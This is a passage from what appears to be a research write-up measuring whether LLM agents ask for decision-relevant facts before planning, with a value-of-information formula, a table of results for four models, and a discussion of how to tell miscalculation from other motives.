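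They measure what a fact h is worth by the loss an agent risks if it doesn't know whether h holds:

Δ(h) = min over plans x of max{loss of x without h, loss of x with h}

A plan's loss is 0 if it is the best possible and 1 if it cannot be carried out. Δ is zero when the same plan is best in both cases, which is true of every twin. In a task about blending sweets, for example, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the profit but leaves the best blend unchanged, so learning the new price has no value for the decision.

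| Model | Questions per task | First plans that nobody could carry out | Average loss of the first plan | Average loss when told every fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 |

The agents planned much better when they had the facts, so most of the loss came from failing to learn them. The operator could send up to 15 messages, and asking questions did not lower the score. By Good's theorem, an agent that used the answers well would have had no reason to stop asking while messages remained, but most of the agents asked far fewer than 15 questions.

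The three models that regularly asked questions learned 39 to 52 per cent of the relevant facts and 32 to 41 per cent of the twins. The gap for each model was between 5 and 12 percentage points, depending on how Tang and colleagues counted. With about 130 relevant facts, 95 twins and one run per task, chance could easily shift a single model's gap by 6 or 7 points. The preference for relevant facts disappeared on the 17 larger tasks with exact values. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions on each of these tasks but learned only 37 per cent of the relevant facts.

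This is the most direct evidence here on whether agents seek information according to its value, and it suggests that they do so only weakly. But the comparison is a little unfair to an agent that calculates that value, because the agent doesn't know the answer will be 10:40 when it decides whether to ask about the second vehicle. If the answer might have been 9:30, which could have changed the plan, asking had some value in advance. A good agent would therefore ask about some twins too.

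The storm version avoids this problem because the agent knows all the yields and probabilities before it decides. The agent still has to do the arithmetic, though, so it might clear the tree at the wrong times because it miscalculated. Researchers could check for this by adding runs in which they tell the agent what the clear view is worth. If it then makes the right choice at every yield, its earlier mistakes came from a wrong estimate. If it still clears the tree when the view is worth nothing, it has some other reason for clearing it.
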